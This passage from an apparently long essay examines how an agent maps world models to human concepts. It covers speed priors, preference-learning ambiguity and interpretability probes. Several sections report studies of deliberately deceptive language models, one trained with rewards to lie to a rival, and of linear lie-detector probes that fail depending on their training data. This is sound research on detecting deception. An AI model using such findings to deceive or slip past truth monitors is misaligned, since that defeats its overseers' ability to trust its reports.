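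Some people might regard the collapse of the wave function as such a shortcut, since a measurement appears to leave only one of many possibilities. Hubinger replies that the universe computes all of them and each observer sees just one. This reply depends on the many-worlds interpretation, which physicists dispute. Schmidhuber agrees that a many-worlds theory is simple, and earlier noted that a simple algorithm could run a discretised version of Schrödinger's wave function. But he expects an observer to end up in a history that a short, fast program can compute. So the two disagree about whether the computation behind the laws is fast, though both think the laws are short.

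The disagreement affects which model an agent would choose. Suppose an exact quantum model has 5,000 bits and takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, an approximate one has 5,500 bits and takes 2⁴⁰, and both fit all past experiments. An agent that minimises description length would choose the exact model, which is 500 bits shorter, while one that minimises Levin complexity would choose the approximation, which scores 460 bits lower. The second agent would predict that a sufficiently large quantum computer will fail. A working one would be evidence against Schmidhuber's assumption, but repeated failures could also be due to poor engineering.

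The prediction guarantee that Filan and colleagues proved for S_Kt may not apply here either, because it may be impossible to estimate a large quantum system's probabilities in polynomial time. But nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't simulate such systems efficiently.

Even if fundamental physics is slow to compute, larger-scale systems may not be. Hubinger suggests that a speed prior could be good at modelling anything that evolution selected for energy efficiency, including people, because efficiency and speed usually go together. This argument somewhat supports using a speed prior for human thought, but gives much less support for using one for gases or galaxies.

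### Different priors for the model and the bridge

An agent could choose its world model by description length and penalize computation time only in the bridge. The laws of physics don't have to be quick to compute, whereas people have to apply their concepts with limited brains. Observations can also correct a short but wrong world model, but they can't distinguish between bridges that make the same predictions.

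Penalizing computation time for both the model and the bridge can have large side effects. Suppose the exact model of a smaller system has 5,000 bits and takes 10¹² steps per prediction, while an approximation has 5,500 bits and takes 10⁹ steps. At λ = 0.001, the value that selected bridge D in the diamond example, the time penalty adds a billion bits to the exact model and a million to the approximation. The agent would reject the exact laws to save computation, and the few bits that decide between bridges would not affect that choice. If the penalty applies only to the bridge, the exact model wins by 500 bits and D still beats P.

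But an agent that scores the model and the bridge together could avoid the time penalty by moving computation from the bridge to the model. If the model ran P's 1,200-bit program and stored the answer, the bridge could read it in one step with perhaps 10 bits of code. P would then total about 1,210 bits with almost no time penalty, so it would score better than D, which has 2,000 bits.

To prevent this, the agent can choose the model first, using only its length and its predictions. The agent would then leave out P's program, which adds 1,200 bits without improving any forecast. This doesn't help if the forecasts require P's answer. A model that predicts what the guards will do may need to compute whether they believe the diamond is safe, and a bridge that reads this belief from the model is fast.

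The agent also has to run its model. No computer could store 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, so in practice the bridge would have to start from the states of an approximation, and those states may leave out details that the exact laws include. An agent with a length prior can keep the exact laws as its account of the world, but the bridge can still use only the states that the agent is able to compute.

### Preferences and errors of reasoning

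If the intended translation is what people would endorse without their mistakes, someone has to separate their preferences from their mistakes. As Mindermann and Armstrong showed, simplicity alone can't do this, even for an agent that already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Besides the pair in which the planner and the reward function are both reversed, they construct others that nobody would accept:

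| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |

Each pair produces exactly the person's behaviour. Any program for a correct pair can also produce the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of these pairs. These pairs are therefore within a few bits of the shortest pair in any reasonable programming language. An agent that adopted the first pair would conclude that the person wants nothing, and one that adopted the second would conclude that the person wants to do whatever they already do.

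Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a reasonable pair is considerably longer. It has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is rational, so a reasonable pair has to include choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

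This part is an argument, not a proof. A long description of a person's biases isn't enough to prove it, because the behaviour is complicated too. If the brain works by planning towards something like a reward, the reasonable pair might be close to the shortest program for the behaviour, though the reversed pair would still be about as short.

In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong extend the result to two measures that count time, Kt and KT, but they only sketch the proof. The extension is immediate for the planner that ignores its reward, because running this planner takes about as long as running the policy.

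The greedy planner in the second row seems slower because it runs the policy ten times to find the best of ten actions, once for each action's reward. This adds only about 3 bits to Kt, but for a policy that takes a billion steps it adds 9 billion bits to KT. Mindermann and Armstrong avoid the extra time by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the planner recognises code that just rewards following a policy, it runs that policy once and returns the action. The same method works for the third row. So the result extends to time penalties, but for these two pairs it requires the assumption that the planner can read the source code.

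The appendix doesn't separately discuss the reversal of a reasonable pair, but a reversed planner need not take noticeably longer, because it can search for the lowest reward instead of the highest. No pair can score much lower than the best program for the behaviour, and the pair with zero reward scores close to that program. A time penalty could therefore give the reasonable pair about the same score as the others, but not a clearly lower one.

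An account of how people plan could instead include limits on their computation. Many apparent errors would then be the best a person can do with little time to think. Mindermann and Armstrong consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly wrong.

A bridge may have access to more than behaviour, because a detailed world model also describes how the brain produces behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. A program for the first motive estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. A program for the second estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is low. Both programs call in this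 hand and are about equally long, so a penalty on length or time gives little reason to prefer either. Looking inside Alice's program would reveal which motive she has, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" stands for that chance. The variables in a brain have no names, so the agent again needs a bridge to find out what they stand for.

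## What have experiments on neural networks shown about restricting the map?

The nearest available evidence on bridges comes from experiments that fit maps from a neural network's internal states to human concepts, such as parts of speech or whether a statement is true. Most of these experiments limit the map's size or form and don't measure its running time, and none of those described here translates a utility function. They give good support to the claim that a restricted map is less able to compute an answer that the network never computed, but much less support to the claim that, among the maps that fit, the one that needs the least computation is the intended one.

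### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal state. If a probe labels each word's part of speech accurately, the network may have computed the parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to compute them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task if the states keep all the information in the input.

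They invented control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A network has no reason to represent random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On states from ELMo, a language model of 2018, the results included these:

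| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe scores each tag by a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, while a hidden layer adds a nonlinear step. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removes 99% of the probe's weights, but lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a point on the real tags, compared with 12 points on the random ones. The probe uses each weight once per word, so its running time falls by about the same proportion. This is evidence that a penalty on size or time limits memorising.

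But size and time don't fully determine how much a probe can memorise. The two probes that compute the 45 scores from ten weighted sums of the state have the same number of weights. They differ only in that the one with a hidden layer replaces negative sums with zero, which takes almost no time and raises accuracy on the random tags from 64.0% to 80.6%. A penalty on weights or steps would be nearly the same for both.

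Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, dispute the idea that probes should be simple, because a network may encode a property in a complicated form that a simple probe would miss. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the states hold. They also object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

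*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn a control task. Its method prompts the network for the tag instead of training a separate classifier, and gets 74.48% of the control task's random tags right. The network's own states may therefore help with the control task, in which case selectivity underrates the probe.

Whether a probe should be simple depends on its purpose. The most accurate probe is a reasonable choice for measuring total information. But an agent choosing a bridge can't rely on accuracy alone, because a state that preserves the whole input contains enough information for the wrong bridges as well as the right one.

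Researchers still use control tasks to check whether probes rely on cues such as position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their accuracy.

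### Maps that can match any algorithm

Some experiments change a network's states as well as read them. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers run it on two inputs and use an alignment map to rewrite each state as a new set of variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They copy the values of those variables from one run into the other, turn the result back into a network state with the inverse map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of tests that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. An alignment map is a kind of bridge, and the test resembles de Blanc's requirement that an action have matching results in both models.

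In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and only selects some of them. The linear map rotates or reflects the whole state. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network, which they can make more powerful by adding layers.

They prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

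- The possible inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some state in every layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Because each state belongs to only one input, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the state, run the algorithm itself and store the results as new variables. After the copying, the inverse map can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map thus performs the algorithm's computation, much like the mapping that lets a list of integers "implement" any computation. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

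In their experiments, training often did find such a map. One task is to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The most powerful maps reached over 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights, which can't do this task. Guessing would give about 50%. Another task is to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained networks.

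The power a map needed depended on how much the network had learned. The largest language model began to solve the sentence task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, and a four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end of training. Each added layer makes the map larger and slower, so once maps with fewer layers fit, a penalty on size or time would favour them, and they rely more on the network's own computation.

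However, a penalty only ranks the maps that fit. In the untrained network, only the more powerful maps fit, so the penalty would still select a map that does the task itself. An agent would also need a maximum score, above which it would conclude that the network doesn't contain the concept.

Testing a map on new cases can expose some invented matches. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training sentences, its accuracy was low. But they found no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network on the task, which suggests that these maps had also learned part of the task. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map can also satisfy its own measure of fit, and leaves simplicity to future work.

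### Cheap maps that connect the wrong things

Restricting the map to linear or nearly linear functions prevents it from running a whole algorithm, but a wrong map may need very little computation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment. A language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender, but connects its output to nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the state that controls the verb. Copying the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

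They call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction in the state separates two classes of input, another direction steers the output, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. A similar theorem covers pure rotations under stricter conditions.

Their experiments used a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on only two of the resulting dimensions. With this map, gender appeared to control the verb in the language model Pythia-1b. They also tested two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, looking for a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Using the slightly more powerful map, they found a variable that produced these changes, which earlier researchers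 had failed to find with rotations alone.

Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model hardly used what the map had found, but it is not proof because, as Sutter and colleagues caution, a network may compensate for a missing part.

The linear map on two dimensions consists of four numbers, which at 32 bits each add 128 bits to its description and a few steps to its running time. A penalty large enough to exclude this map over four numbers would also exclude any correct map that needed slightly more than a rotation. The geometry gives a better test. When the researchers fitted the same kind of map to real subject-verb agreement, each sentence lay in the region that produced its own output. In the two parasitic cases, the direction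 that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### When the model's answers are false

A map to the concept of truth should still work when a model's answers are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly if a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. For example, if the prompt contained Bob, models judging sums were trained to accept an answer whose first digit was one too high.

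They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the models' untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

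In Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's answer agree, so a probe trained on them could learn to report either. The same problem arises in choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator. Probes on the middle layers usually reported the true answer, while probes on later layers sometimes reported the model's output. Since all the probes were linear, linearity can't explain the difference.

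Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's wrong answers, which roughly simulates a mistaken supervisor. On Alice's prompts, these probes did not switch to the correct answers that the model gave. This suggests that a linear probe can carry a supervisor's mistakes into new cases as well as it can carry the truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much a linear probe's performance can depend on the examples used to fit it. The study used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, stated in the prompt, correctly to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. The trained model lied on every rival trial. At its final layer, a linear probe fitted only to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of trials with different bits in the wrong order. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label,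 scored 1.000.

The true bit and the answer the task requires are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so fitting a probe to ally trials alone cannot distinguish them. The two probes have the same form and number of weights and read the same layer, so a penalty on size or time would not favor either. Their results differed because of their training data, although Jayabahu notes that the second probe also had about twice as many examples and that he did not compare equal numbers.

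Two probes that fit the ally trials equally well can give nearly opposite results on the rival trials. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to that prompt and a probe fitted to another prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes on personas that contradict the facts. Since all eight are linear, it describes their training data as the biggest difference between them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. But Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no labelled lies to train on.

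A probe's success also doesn't prove that a model represented the truth internally but gave a different answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) finds that linear probes are more accurate at judging answers than the models' own responses, largely because the probes' probabilities are better calibrated. The probes were trained on many examples of the task, while the models answered without any.

### Counting the layers before the probe

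One rule in these experiments is close to a time penalty. Mallen and colleagues select the earliest layer whose probe performs nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of examples used in training. A network computes its layers in order, so this rule favours answers that are available after less computation. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar penalty that counted the predictor's time as well as the reporter's. Mallen and colleagues chose their rule because probes on middle layers generalised better than probes on later ones, not to save time.

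The rule would also have helped in Jayabahu's main experiment, where the probe fitted only to ally trials reached 1.000 at earlier layers before it reversed. But the prompt states the bit, so an early layer may contain only a copy of it.

In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the test was repeated, a probe fitted only to ally trials scored at most 0.551 at every layer Jayabahu sampled, so preferring early layers could not have helped. The repetition is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly.
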